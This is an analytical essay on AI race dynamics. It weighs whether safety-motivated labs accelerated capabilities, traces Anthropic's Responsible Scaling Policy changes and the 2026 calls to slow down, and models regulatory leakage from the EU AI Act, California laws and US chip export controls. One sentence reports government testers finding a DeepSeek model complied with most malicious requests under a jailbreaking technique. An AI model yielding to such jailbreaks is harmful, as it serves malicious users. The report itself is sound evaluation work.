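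Rivals' researchers noticed GPT-3 immediately, but most of their executives did not change their plans. Hao reports that DeepMind devoted more resources to language models in response. Irving, who had moved there from OpenAI, had already circulated a memo in favour of scaling them. Google's head of research proposed pooling computing power to train one giant model, and researchers at Meta asked for similar resources, but the leaders of both companies declined. Chinese companies treated large models as just another research topic. All of them made large models a priority only after ChatGPT's release.

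This history makes it harder to argue that someone else would soon have done the same. If Google's leaders would not pay for a giant model after seeing GPT-3, they probably would not have built the first one. A Chinese researcher told Hao that no team in China could have raised $1 billion for the technology without clearly explaining what it would be good for. But GPT-3 alone did not start the commercial race. OpenAI released ChatGPT nearly two years after Amodei left.

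Anthropic may have hastened ChatGPT's release. Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in *The Atlantic* in 2023 that OpenAI's leaders gave staff only a few weeks to launch a chatbot, amid rumours that Anthropic was developing one. Anthropic had trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in 2022, but kept it for safety research instead of releasing it. If the report is right, Anthropic intensified the race while holding its own product back, because OpenAI believed a rival might release one first.

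One critic, who admits to giving only one side of the argument, guesses that OpenAI brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years, but gives no calculation. The estimate also covers the whole company, so only part of the speedup could be due to the safety movement. Radford, who created the GPT series, and Sutskever, an early believer in scale, were not safety researchers at the time, and Microsoft wanted a product.

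The main defence of this period is Christiano's overhang argument, that scaling models early made later progress less abrupt. In hindsight, he thought this effect was real and probably worth more than all the extra safety research that slower progress would have allowed. The critic replies that buying more chips encourages manufacturers to make more, so early scaling also increases the computing power available later. Nvidia did expand production as demand grew, which weakens Christiano's argument but does not show which effect was larger.

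### Does founding a laboratory count?

Christiano estimates that safety research does about 1% as much harm as good, but he counts the training of GPT-3 as deliberate capabilities work, so his estimate leaves out most of this history. Excluding the safety movement's largest projects will make the movement look harmless. Critics who want to include the laboratories point out that their founders acted on their beliefs about safety, often with money from donors who shared those beliefs.

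Whether to count the actions of safety-motivated laboratories as effects of safety work depends on what one is trying to decide. A researcher choosing whether to study interpretability needs to know what interpretability research does, and the decision to train GPT-3 has no bearing on that. A donor asked to fund a new safety-motivated laboratory needs to know what the earlier ones did, as does anyone judging whether the safety movement as a whole has made the world safer.

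If the calculation includes the laboratories, their effect can easily outweigh everything else in it. Suppose they brought dangerous AI forward by six months. At Christiano's rate of ten months of lost safety research for each month of acceleration, they would have to provide benefits worth five years of the whole field's work to make up for this. If the rate was only two months in those years, they would need to provide one year's worth, which is much easier to imagine.

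Critics of these laboratories have to weigh the benefits as well as the harms. The laboratories have produced much of the best-known work on interpretability, RLHF and tests for dangerous capabilities. Some of their researchers would have done similar work elsewhere, but without access to the strongest models. Similarly, the harms include only the acceleration that would not have happened without safety-motivated founders.

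### The case for taking part

In a July 2025 interview with the podcaster Rob Wiblin, Holden Karnofsky defended taking part in the race. Karnofsky previously ran Open Philanthropy, a foundation that is a major funder of AI safety, and works at Anthropic. His wife, Daniela Amodei, is Anthropic's president and co-founder, so the family has a large financial stake in its success.

Many people see AI development as a prisoner's dilemma, in which every company would prefer a general slowdown but none will slow down alone. On this view, a company that joins the race helps prevent the slowdown everyone wants. Karnofsky thinks most AI companies do not want a slowdown. Some of their leaders do not believe in the risks, and others may be willing to accept a 10% chance of destroying the world for a 10% chance of building the most successful business in history. He expects these leaders would be delighted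 if Anthropic withdrew, and would find it easier to recruit. Even if everyone who shares his fears stayed away from AI companies, he thinks progress would slow only slightly, and mainly because fewer talented people would be working on capabilities. He would welcome slower progress in itself but thinks their absence would do more harm than good.

He told Wiblin that a company at the frontier can reduce risk in ways that outsiders cannot. It can develop safety measures cheap enough for competitors to adopt, try out policies that governments might later require, and gather evidence about what the strongest models can do. He also thinks that even good companies cannot make the risk low without government policy.

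This argument is about leaving the race in 2025, when several rich companies were already in it. It is a much weaker defence of what safety-minded people did in 2015 or 2019, when few companies were trying to build giant language models. Several of today's rivals entered the field because of what OpenAI achieved. The slight slowdown is only Karnofsky's guess, but in Gan's model the other two laboratories slow down considerably when one almost stops. Nobody has measured which of these reactions is more realistic.

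The philosopher Joe Carlsmith reaches a more hesitant conclusion in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025). He wrote it just before starting work at Anthropic, where he helps decide its models' character and values. He thinks the company does more good than harm in expectation, because he considers it unusually likely to take useful actions that only frontier laboratories can take, and he thinks these outweigh its contribution to the race. But he is less sure than he would like that its overall effect is good. He feels worse about the AI industry when he imagines it without Anthropic, but he warns that this comparison can mislead, since many of the company's staff might have done valuable safety work elsewhere.

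Carlsmith concedes a good deal to the critics. He agrees that Anthropic's researchers have meaningfully accelerated capabilities, citing Amodei's work on the early GPT models as an example. He puts the chance that AI will destroy humanity's future at 10% or more, and thinks Anthropic could play an important part in such a disaster. He believes the company might one day need to drop out of the race unilaterally, and wishes he were more confident that it would. He is wary of any case for Anthropic that depends on it doing good even when that would cripple its business.

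Anthropic's history shows why that caution is reasonable. In March 2023 the company said that it did not want to speed up capabilities, and that it had begun releasing Claude only once the gap between it and other public models had narrowed. A month later TechCrunch reported that Anthropic was telling investors it would spend $1 billion over 18 months to build a model ten times as capable as the best then available. Carlsmith says there is some evidence that early investors thought Anthropic had promised not to push the frontier. He distinguishes breaking a promise from abandoning a sincere reluctance, and notes that the company had made sacrifices to hold back. The distinction matters very little for the effect on the race, though, because in either case donors and employees who supported a cautious laboratory in 2021 had helped to create a leading competitor by 2026.

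### The race to the top

Amodei hopes that careful companies can start a "race to the top", in which developers compete to be responsible rather than rush to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. Other companies can adopt the safety methods Anthropic publishes, and the public can use its analyses of risk to demand better oversight. Good practices also attract employees. When candidates choose Anthropic because of a particular practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says these companies almost always become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates do this. He admits that the strategy works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also accelerates the field.

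A rough calculation shows how much influence would be needed. Suppose that over some period a careful laboratory has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe and each of its three rivals has a 4% chance, all independent of one another. The total risk is:

1 − 0.98 × 0.96³ = 13.3%

Without the careful laboratory, the total risk would be 11.5% if its rivals behaved no differently. Because the laboratory adds some danger of its own, it lowers the total risk only if each rival's risk would be at least 4.6% without it, which means its example must reduce every rival's risk by about a seventh. The reduction must be larger if the laboratory's presence also makes its rivals hurry. It could be smaller if the laboratory were safer itself, or if it took customers and computing power away from its rivals.

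Policies for managing catastrophic risk are the best-documented case of rivals following Anthropic. In September 2023 the company published its Responsible Scaling Policy, or RSP, which set out the safeguards it would need before developing or releasing more dangerous models. Similar documents followed:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 2023 | OpenAI publishes a draft Preparedness Framework |
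| May 2024 | Google DeepMind publishes its Frontier Safety Framework; days later, 16 companies agree at a summit in Seoul to publish such policies |
| February 2025 | Meta, Microsoft and Amazon publish frameworks and xAI publishes a draft, around the deadline set in Seoul |
| September 2025 | California adopts a law requiring large frontier developers to publish a framework |

OpenAI and Google DeepMind acted within eight months and before any law required it, which fits Amodei's account. But they also had other reasons to act. The safety organisation METR had helped to develop the idea and was promoting it to other developers. The British government had asked leading companies to publish their safety policies before its November 2023 summit. The timing of the later frameworks suggests that the Seoul agreement influenced the companies that adopted them more than competition for recruits did.

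Regulation therefore explains some of the copying, but Anthropic's example may have helped bring about that regulation. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, says that company frameworks served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. This matches Karnofsky's argument that companies can try out policies for governments. If legislators would not have acted without a working example, Anthropic deserves credit even for frameworks that companies published because the law required them, but it deserves very little if legislators would have written similar rules anyway.

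A published framework also does not make a company safe. Rivals can copy the document without its expensive parts, and the race to the top is most likely to spread cheap measures. Karnofsky drew a similar lesson from farm animal welfare campaigns. Protesters quickly persuaded companies to promise to switch to cage-free eggs because the change was cheap, and he told Wiblin that perhaps half or more of the companies kept their promises. Pausing AI development while competitors continue is far more expensive.

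### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) did include a demanding promise to pause if the company's safeguards were not ready before its models reached the next level of danger, according to GovAI. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the RSP as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable.

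Anthropic replaced this commitment in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says the company cannot commit to following the industry-wide recommendations on its own. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. The company says this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

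The new policy retains some conditional promises about highly capable models, which this version defines as those that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
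| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of this kind | To delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs |
| A competitor has a significantly better precaution that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

None of these promises requires a delay when a careless competitor is close behind, which is when race models predict the strongest temptation to cut corners. Amodei says American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so the first promise may seldom apply.

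Anthropic's reasoning could be right. In the calculation above, a pause by the careful laboratory lowers the total risk if its rivals carry on exactly as before, but raises it if they become sufficiently less careful without its research and example. The result depends on the size of that influence, which the policy does not estimate. Any company that thinks it is more careful than its competitors can also make this argument, even if it is wrong about that. OpenAI had already announced a similar exception in April 2025, saying it might relax its own requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

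A promise that a company would break under pressure can be worse than no promise, because it gives regulators and employees false assurance. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy also adds some safeguards. The company must publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months. If it justifies going ahead mainly by citing the risks competitors create, it must describe those competitors and its own efforts to warn the public. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the company's public mission, must then approve the report. But Anthropic chooses the outside reviewers, and the policy gives nobody outside the company the power to make it stop.

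Later versions soften the change without reversing it. In April 2026, Anthropic clarified in version 3.1 that it might pause even when none of the conditional promises applied. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, says the company "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases to make its models safer. The criteria for when the conditional promises apply also changed. A model now counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automated research appears to have doubled the pace of AI progress and further acceleration looks likely. The second condition is not met if obstacles slow progress as much as AI speeds it up.

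Critics can fairly cite version 3.0 as evidence that competition weakens a safety-motivated company's commitments, while defenders can say that Anthropic recognised a real problem and was open about it. The policy is harder to reconcile with the strongest form of the race-to-the-top argument, which holds that one company's good example leads the others to match it. If Anthropic had been confident of that, it would have had less reason to make its promises depend on what competitors do.

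### Calls for a slower pace

By September 2026 Anthropic was in a much stronger position to influence others. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for AI capabilities to improve more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that democratic governments work with industry to control the pace, and that the United States seek an understanding with China while keeping its limits on chip exports.

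Altman and Musk supported Amodei within days, according to *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Wheatley, 2026). Amodei notes that later that month the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, recommended steps similar to his plan for outside evaluators. In November he outlined legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and evaluators inside companies, limit how quickly AI systems could be used to build their successors, and let the government help set the pace of development. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all asked for strict limits on the same day at the start of December.

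An outsider might not have had the same effect. Tens of thousands of people signed the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause, and no leading laboratory paused. But AI was far more capable by 2026 and its dangers were easier to see, so other executives may have been reaching the same view without Amodei. Their support has also required little of them so far. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a "chilly reception" in Washington, outside Anthropic, for Amodei's November proposals.

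Some critics doubt the companies' motives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. He asks whether the industry should police itself at all. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) suggests that the companies may want rules that protect their market position from new competitors. Bolt (2026), in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*, reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, asked why companies needed the government's permission to slow down.

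Sacks's question is a weak test of the companies' sincerity, because a company that would gladly slow down if its rivals did and one that is only pretending will both keep going without an agreement. Support for a binding rule with independent checks would be better evidence, but a leading company might support such a rule to protect its lead. The best test is therefore whether it accepts a rule that restricts it more than it restricts its competitors, such as a limit that applies only to the most capable models.

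Anthropic has slowed down a little on its own. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve its security and the quality of its alignment work. It will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using that model in research on better ones. Amodei, the CEO, called six weeks very substantial in such a close race. A delay of that length would use up half of a three-month lead. This shows that a company can make a modest unilateral sacrifice without leaving the race, but it is weak evidence that Anthropic would make a much larger one, especially now that it has public shareholders.

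The response also creates a problem for Karnofsky's defence. He argued in 2025 that the race was not mainly a coordination problem, because most companies did not want to slow down. If Altman and Musk were sincere in 2026, either he was wrong about some important competitors or they had changed their minds. That would strengthen the case that Anthropic can influence its rivals, but weaken the excuse that they would have raced at full speed whatever Anthropic did.

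### Telling the two accounts apart

Internal records of when and why rivals decided to spend more on language models would be the most useful evidence about the founding period. If Google or Meta had already approved large projects for their own reasons before they saw OpenAI's results, the critics' estimate of several years would be too high. Hao's reporting suggests they had not. Records from late 2022 could also show whether OpenAI would have released ChatGPT just as soon without the rumours about Anthropic.

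A researcher could test the race-to-the-top claim by listing the costly practices that Anthropic introduced and recording when, if ever, each competitor adopted them. The most informative cases would be those where no government was demanding the practice, particularly if rivals' internal messages mentioned lost recruits or customers. The researcher would also need to compare how readily companies adopted practices from outsiders such as METR. If they adopted those just as readily, Anthropic's position at the frontier would not explain its influence.

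Anthropic's recent delays offer a smaller test. If OpenAI and Google adopt similar waiting periods before a law requires them, the defenders' account becomes more plausible. If they use the six weeks to catch up, that supports Anthropic's claim that unilateral restraint is risky, but also suggests that its example has little effect on the companies it most needs to influence.

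## Does regulation shift development to less careful developers?

A law can hold many companies to the same standard, so careful developers do not have to pause alone. But developers outside the law's reach may take over some of the work it discourages. Leakage is the share of that work they take over. If those developers are much less careful, a law meant to lower the risk of catastrophe can raise it.

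Nobody has yet shown that AI safety laws in Europe or California have driven development elsewhere, but the laws are new and California's is mild. American controls on chip exports have had a more visible side effect. They gave China a stronger reason to make its own chips.

### How work escapes a rule

A developer can avoid strict rules by moving its offices or training runs somewhere with weaker ones, but only if the rules depend on where the developer is. OpenAI has warned that this "regulatory arbitrage" will take AI development to countries with minimal oversight, according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), a critique of the idea that safety rules slow development too much. Other technology laws have prompted similar warnings. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) quotes Konstantinos Komaitis's prediction that burdensome British rules would lead hosting providers to move their servers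 abroad.

Regulated developers can also lose customers and engineers even if no company relocates. If compliance delays a product or makes it more expensive, customers may switch to an unregulated rival, and engineers may follow them. The rival may be abroad or a smaller company in the same city, since some AI laws apply only to the largest developers.

Export restrictions can also fail by leading a country that can no longer buy advanced chips to build its own supply. This takes years and a lot of public money, but once the factories exist, the restricting country has lost much of its influence over who gets chips.

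Some work that regulation stops in one place is never resumed in another. *To Build or Not to Build?* (2026), a study of why organisations abandon AI systems, uses the term "regulatory flight" for decisions not to develop a technology in regions with stricter rules. Such a decision shifts development elsewhere only if the organisation continues the project in another region or someone else takes it up.

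### When leakage makes a rule harmful

Suppose a rule makes regulated developers do Q fewer units of AI development, each of which carried a risk of r1. Some of this work reappears with other developers, whose risk per unit is r2. If the rule has no other effect:

change in total risk = Q × (leakage × r2 − r1)

The rule backfires when this is positive, which means when:

leakage > r1 / r2

If other developers are twice as risky as the regulated ones, a rule increases total risk when more than 50% of the work it prevents moves to them. If they are five times as risky, the threshold is 20%. If they are just as careful, the rule increases total risk only if it creates more work elsewhere than it prevents.

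Most safety rules are meant to change how developers work, though, and any reduction in the amount of work is a side effect. Suppose regulated developers do 100 units of work at a risk of 1 each. A rule reduces this to 90 units at a risk of 0.8, and half of the lost 10 units reappear with developers whose risk is 3. The total risk is then:

90 × 0.8 + 5 × 3 = 87

Risk falls from 100 to 87 even though leakage is 50%, well above the r1 / r2 ratio of 33%. Making 90 units safer removes 18 points of risk, more than the 15 that the five units of careless development add.

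To include this benefit in the formula, let A be the original amount of work and r1* the regulated developers' risk per unit under the rule. The rule backfires when:

leakage > [Q × r1 + (A − Q) × (r1 − r1*)] / (Q × r2)

In the example, the limit is 28 / 30, or 93%. A rule that barely improves the safety of the remaining work would backfire at a much lower level of leakage. With the same loss of work and 50% leakage, a rule would have to make the remaining work about 6% safer to break even. The rules most likely to backfire are therefore those that are expensive to obey but do little for safety.

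These formulas assume that risk adds up across developers. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn that the least cautious developer may determine the outcome. If so, a small shift of work to a reckless developer at the frontier could raise risk more than the averages suggest, while a larger shift to a company far behind might raise it very little. Developers who are behind also learn from the leaders' papers and train on the outputs of the leaders' models. A rule that slows the leaders can therefore slow developers it does not cover, which would make leakage negative.

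### Leakage from climate policy

Economists have studied leakage closely in climate policy, where a carbon price in one country can shift heavy industry to another. They usually measure leakage in emissions rather than activity, so leakage of 27% means that emissions elsewhere rise by 27 tonnes for every 100 tonnes the policy prevents at home. This figure already accounts for how dirty the foreign factories are, so it isn't comparable with r1 / r2, and the policy raises total emissions only if leakage exceeds 100%. In the AI example, the equivalent figure is 54%, because the regulated developers' risk falls by 28 and the others' rises by 15.

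*Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, 2026) reviews research on schemes that cap emissions and let companies trade permits. *How different climate policies affect carbon leakage through trade* (Hemmerlé, Kruse and Pisu) estimates leakage from data on trade in manufactured goods. IISD's *Addressing Carbon Leakage* cites observational research by the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The table shows the estimates from these sources.

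| Source | Evidence | Leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 25 modelling studies of emissions trading | mean 27%, range −8% to 90% |
| Hemmerlé and colleagues | trade in 14 manufacturing sectors and 49 countries, 2000–2020 | median 3%, mean 14% |
| IMF research cited by IISD | observed leakage | mean 25% |
| OECD research cited by IISD | observed leakage | mean 13% |

On these averages, climate policies keep most of their benefit, but leakage varies widely. Hemmerlé and colleagues found much higher leakage in small open economies and in industries such as basic metals. One study in Chen and colleagues' review estimated leakage of 42% as American power plants switched from coal to gas, but warned that the total might exceed 100% because coal exports and gas production also rose.

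Chen and colleagues found that the observed effects of emissions trading differ from model predictions. Across the observational studies they pooled, emissions trading had no statistically significant effect on international trade or on transfers of emissions within companies. But it clearly affected investment, as firms put new subsidiaries outside the regulated area. IISD suggests that early studies of the European scheme may have found little leakage because carbon prices were low and companies received many free permits.

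Even a mild rule can cause leakage. China's pilot carbon-pricing schemes led firms to invest elsewhere, even though the average price was only about $5 a tonne. Rules with a size threshold can also shift resources to smaller, more polluting firms in the same country. But leakage can be negative. Companies covered by schemes in Tokyo and neighbouring Saitama also reduced emissions at sites outside the schemes, apparently because they used the same energy-saving methods there.

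AI differs from heavy industry in ways that could make leakage either lower or higher. Only a few companies can make advanced AI chips, and a large share of the chips come from Taiwan. An unregulated developer that wants to take over a competitor's work has to compete for these chips, which limits how quickly it can grow. Governments that control the supply of chips can also use that control to extend their rules abroad.

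However, researchers can move abroad much more easily than a steelworks can, and they take their knowledge with them. Customers can use a model hosted in another country, and developers can rent computing power there. The climate studies found more investment leakage in industries that are easy to move and need less capital. AI companies have expensive data centres but very mobile staff, so the climate averages are a poor guide to leakage in AI.

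### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, gives developers little reason to relocate. It applies to anyone who puts an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based. *Red Teaming AI Policy* quotes a passage in the Act's preamble that extends the rules to providers in other countries if they intend their systems' output for use in the EU, expressly to prevent circumvention. A laboratory that moved from Paris to Dubai would still have to comply if it wanted European customers, and so would any rival competing for those customers.

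Companies can look for loopholes instead. For example, they might put a person between an AI system's recommendation and the final decision, then argue that the output came from the person. They can also stay out of the European market or enter it late.

GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* measured how often the second response happened across 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Compared with the United States, 11% of the releases reached the EU late or not at all, as did 7% in Britain. Meta had the highest rate in the EU, at about 26%.

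The researchers found 68 delays or missing releases and tentatively attributed 56 of them mainly to regulation. The most common obstacle was data protection law, particularly its rules on training with personal data. They found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused any of them, but this result is early because the Act's provisions on general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the study's data ended before enforcement was due to begin in August 2026.

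These delays are not good evidence of leakage in AI development, because the four companies are American and kept developing the same models whether or not Europeans could use them. The delays reduced Europeans' access, but most releases arrived on time, which suggests that companies usually find the European market worth the trouble. In the first five months of 2026, no publicly released model was late or missing in the EU or Britain. GovAI thought that American national security policy might by then be the greater barrier to European access, since export controls had led Anthropic to withdraw its Fable and Mythos models.

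The Act has less influence over models that companies do not sell. A laboratory outside Europe could use its most powerful model internally, for instance to automate AI research, without putting it on the European market. Controlling access to European customers would give the EU little leverage over such a model, which might be among the most dangerous.

### The exodus from California

The clearest predictions that regulation would drive developers away came in 2024, during a dispute over a California bill called SB 1047. The bill, introduced by Senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers of the most expensive models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. OpenAI (2024) wrote to Wiener that the bill would slow innovation and lead "world-class engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state". The letter also quoted Zoe Lofgren, a member of Congress from California, who saw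 a real risk that companies would incorporate elsewhere or not release their models in California.

Fortune (2024) reported that Wiener called this a "tired argument" because the bill would cover any business that offered its services to Californians, wherever it had its headquarters. Companies would therefore gain very little by incorporating elsewhere, as they were predicted to do. They could still withhold models from California, as was also predicted, but they would lose customers in the most populous American state.

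Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in September 2024, partly because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when he thought smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. His objection also raises the concern that development could shift from companies above the threshold to those below it. OpenAI had asked for federal rules instead, which would at least prevent companies from avoiding regulation by moving to another state.

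A year later, Newsom signed a different bill by Senator Scott Wiener, SB 53. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes the law's approach as trusting AI companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while giving public bodies the power to verify the companies' claims. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that legislators weakened the bill after the industry lobbied against it. According to Wiener's office, SB 53 put into law commitments that leading companies had already made voluntarily.

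The AI industry did not leave San Francisco. Kaufman's *San Francisco's AI Rebound Is Real, and So Is the Concentration Risk* (2026) reports that Anthropic grew from 940 staff at the end of 2024 to about 5,300 in late September 2026 and signed a 13-year lease in the city. Tenants leased about 6.4 million square feet of offices there in the first half of 2026, and AI companies accounted for much of the demand, according to The Real Deal's *SF office leasing activity rides AI wave to near 30-year high* (2026). Dina's *AI is now nearly half of US tech office demand* (2026) reports that AI companies made up 46% of demand for technology offices nationwide, and that a single San Francisco district had a quarter of it.

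This is good evidence against a mass departure after SB 53, but it cannot rule out a small effect. The AI boom was so large that the city's industry could have grown quickly even if the law had driven some companies away. Office leases also do not show where companies train their models. Anthropic had publicly supported SB 53, so its growth is weak evidence about companies that opposed the law.

The boom also doesn't prove that OpenAI was wrong about SB 1047, a stricter bill that never took effect. A better test of SB 53 would compare developers just large enough to be subject to its main requirements with similar companies just below the threshold. If the law causes leakage, the larger companies should move more of their staff out of California, or lose more employees and customers to the smaller ones.

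Other states have not consistently responded to California's law by trying to attract the state's developers with lighter rules. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) notes that New York and Illinois have passed their own laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Each new state law leaves developers fewer places to move to avoid regulation and fewer customers they can serve without complying.

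### American chip controls

Chip controls restrict foreign developers rather than domestic ones. In October 2022 the United States banned sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and much of the equipment for making them. The government's main reason was national security, but some people concerned about AI safety also support the controls. A shortage of chips can slow Chinese laboratories, which American safety laws do not cover, and give American developers more time to be careful.

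Some evidence suggests that the controls have slowed Chinese laboratories. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips and had never been money. In August 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that DeepSeek had delayed a new model after failing to train it on chips from the Chinese company Huawei, and had gone back to Nvidia chips for training. Both accounts suggest that Chinese chips were not yet an adequate substitute.

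The controls also encouraged China to make better chips and to use chips more efficiently. In August 2023, less than a year after the first controls, Huawei released a phone with an advanced processor made by the Chinese manufacturer SMIC. DeepSeek trained the base model for R1 on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips. Nvidia had slowed the connections between these chips to comply with the original controls, and DeepSeek's engineers wrote special software to work around this. They reported that the final training run would have cost about $5.6 million at market rental prices, not counting earlier research and experiments.

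Some of this would have happened anyway. China set up a large national fund for its chip industry in 2014, eight years before the controls, and SMIC was already making chips of a similar generation to the phone's processor by mid-2022. In 2025 Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying Nvidia chips that the United States still allowed them to import. Efficiency saves money even for developers with plenty of chips, so American laboratories pursue it too. Only the chips and efficiency gains that the controls caused count as leakage.

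A rough example shows how much would be needed for the controls to fail completely. Suppose Chinese laboratories would have had 100 units of computing power without the controls, and the controls take away 60. Domestic factories add 15 units that they would not otherwise have made, and engineers find ways to get 20% more out of every unit. The laboratories then have the equivalent of:

(40 + 15) × 1.2 = 66 units

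They have recovered 26 of the 60 units, so leakage is about 43%. The same laboratories do the work either way, so r1 / r2 is close to 1 and leakage would have to exceed about 100% for the controls to increase total risk. That threshold would be lower if the controls made the laboratories less careful, for example by making them hurry to catch up or refuse to cooperate on safety.

Leakage from chip controls probably grows over time, because new factories take years to build. The controls might greatly reduce China's computing power in their first few years but leave it with a larger independent chip industry ten years later. They therefore appeal more to people who expect dangerous AI soon than to those who expect it much later. Independent Chinese production would also make it harder to enforce a future agreement by controlling the supply of chips.

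Meanwhile, Chinese companies found other ways to get computing power, including renting it from data centres in other countries. A new US Commerce Department rule took effect on 19 November 2026. The department's export control bureau said the rule would prevent companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions (BIS, 2026).

According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule requires a licence for advanced chips used in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. It also requires a licence to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American companies operating there.

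The rule could slow Chinese laboratories considerably. *The Business Times* reported in November 2026, citing unnamed sources, that the Chinese laboratory Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost access to foreign data centres entirely. But the rule also makes Chinese chips more valuable by closing off a cheaper alternative. The rule is too recent for anyone to have measured either effect.

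The United States has not consistently tried to deny China computing power. Rendall and colleagues note that the government repeatedly loosened its controls, for instance by allowing sales of Nvidia's powerful H200 chip to China under certain conditions. These changes make the effect of the controls harder to estimate, since Chinese companies had access to different chips at different times and may have stockpiled them.

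### Falling behind China

The most common leakage argument against American safety rules is that they would let China overtake the United States. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that the United States should compete hard to stay ahead, partly so that it could use some of its lead time to make AI safe. He thought it could then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. He also feared that superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, could let a dictatorship last indefinitely.

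Rendall and colleagues doubt that this plan would work. China would have to let the United States reach superintelligence first, but it might attack to prevent that. The American government would also have to use its lead for safety, and they think the Trump administration has shown little interest in doing so. An American monopoly could also help a dictator in the United States.

They also question whether China is racing. They see no clear sign in its public statements or behaviour that it is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, and they do not see the secrecy and technology controls typical of the nuclear arms race. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who found that people and organisations associated with the United States had created and promoted almost all of the race narrative. They warn, however, that China may start racing if it comes to believe that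 the United States is. Public statements are limited evidence of what a government is doing in secret, so this evidence weakens the case that China is racing but does not disprove it.

Even if China did gain ground, total risk would depend on how careful its developers are. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* calls the "wild west" of Chinese AI development largely a myth. Since 2023 China has required companies to submit many public chatbots for a security assessment, and the Chinese developer Zhipu was one of the 16 companies that promised in Seoul to publish safety policies. But the assessments focus on political content and social stability, so passing them does not show that a developer can control a very powerful system.

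Other evidence suggests that Chinese developers are less careful. In mid-2025, the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, graded seven companies on safety. DeepSeek and Zhipu got an F, while Anthropic got the best grade, a C+. The same year, American government testers reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when they used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for American models. But the testers worked for a government that wants American AI to prevail, and the institute's grades depended heavily on what companies disclosed. Meta and xAI got a D, so some American companies might be closer to the Chinese ones in safety than to Anthropic.

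The value of an American safety rule depends on how much safer it makes American AI and how much it helps China. Suppose there is a 20% chance that China develops superintelligence first, and the risk of catastrophe is 15% if it does and 10% if the United States does. The overall risk is then 11%. A rule that lowers the American risk to 8% reduces the overall risk as long as China's chance of being first stays below about 43%. If the rule lowers the American risk only to 9.8%, China's chance must stay below about 23%.

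People who think that a Chinese victory would itself be a catastrophe will reach a different answer. If they put the risk at 50% instead of 15%, even the stronger rule does harm once China's chance of winning exceeds about 24%. This disagreement is partly about what China's government would do with an AI system that worked as intended, so better evidence about Chinese safety practices would not settle it.

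### Joint rules

Applying the same rule to more developers reduces leakage because the work has fewer places to go. In Chen and colleagues' review, a scheme that covered an additional 10% of the world's emissions had a leakage rate about 5 percentage points lower. One modelling study in the review predicted that leakage through lost competitiveness would fall from 28% to 3% if China joined the EU's efforts. Measures such as taxes on high-carbon imports also reduced leakage, but by only about 9 percentage points.

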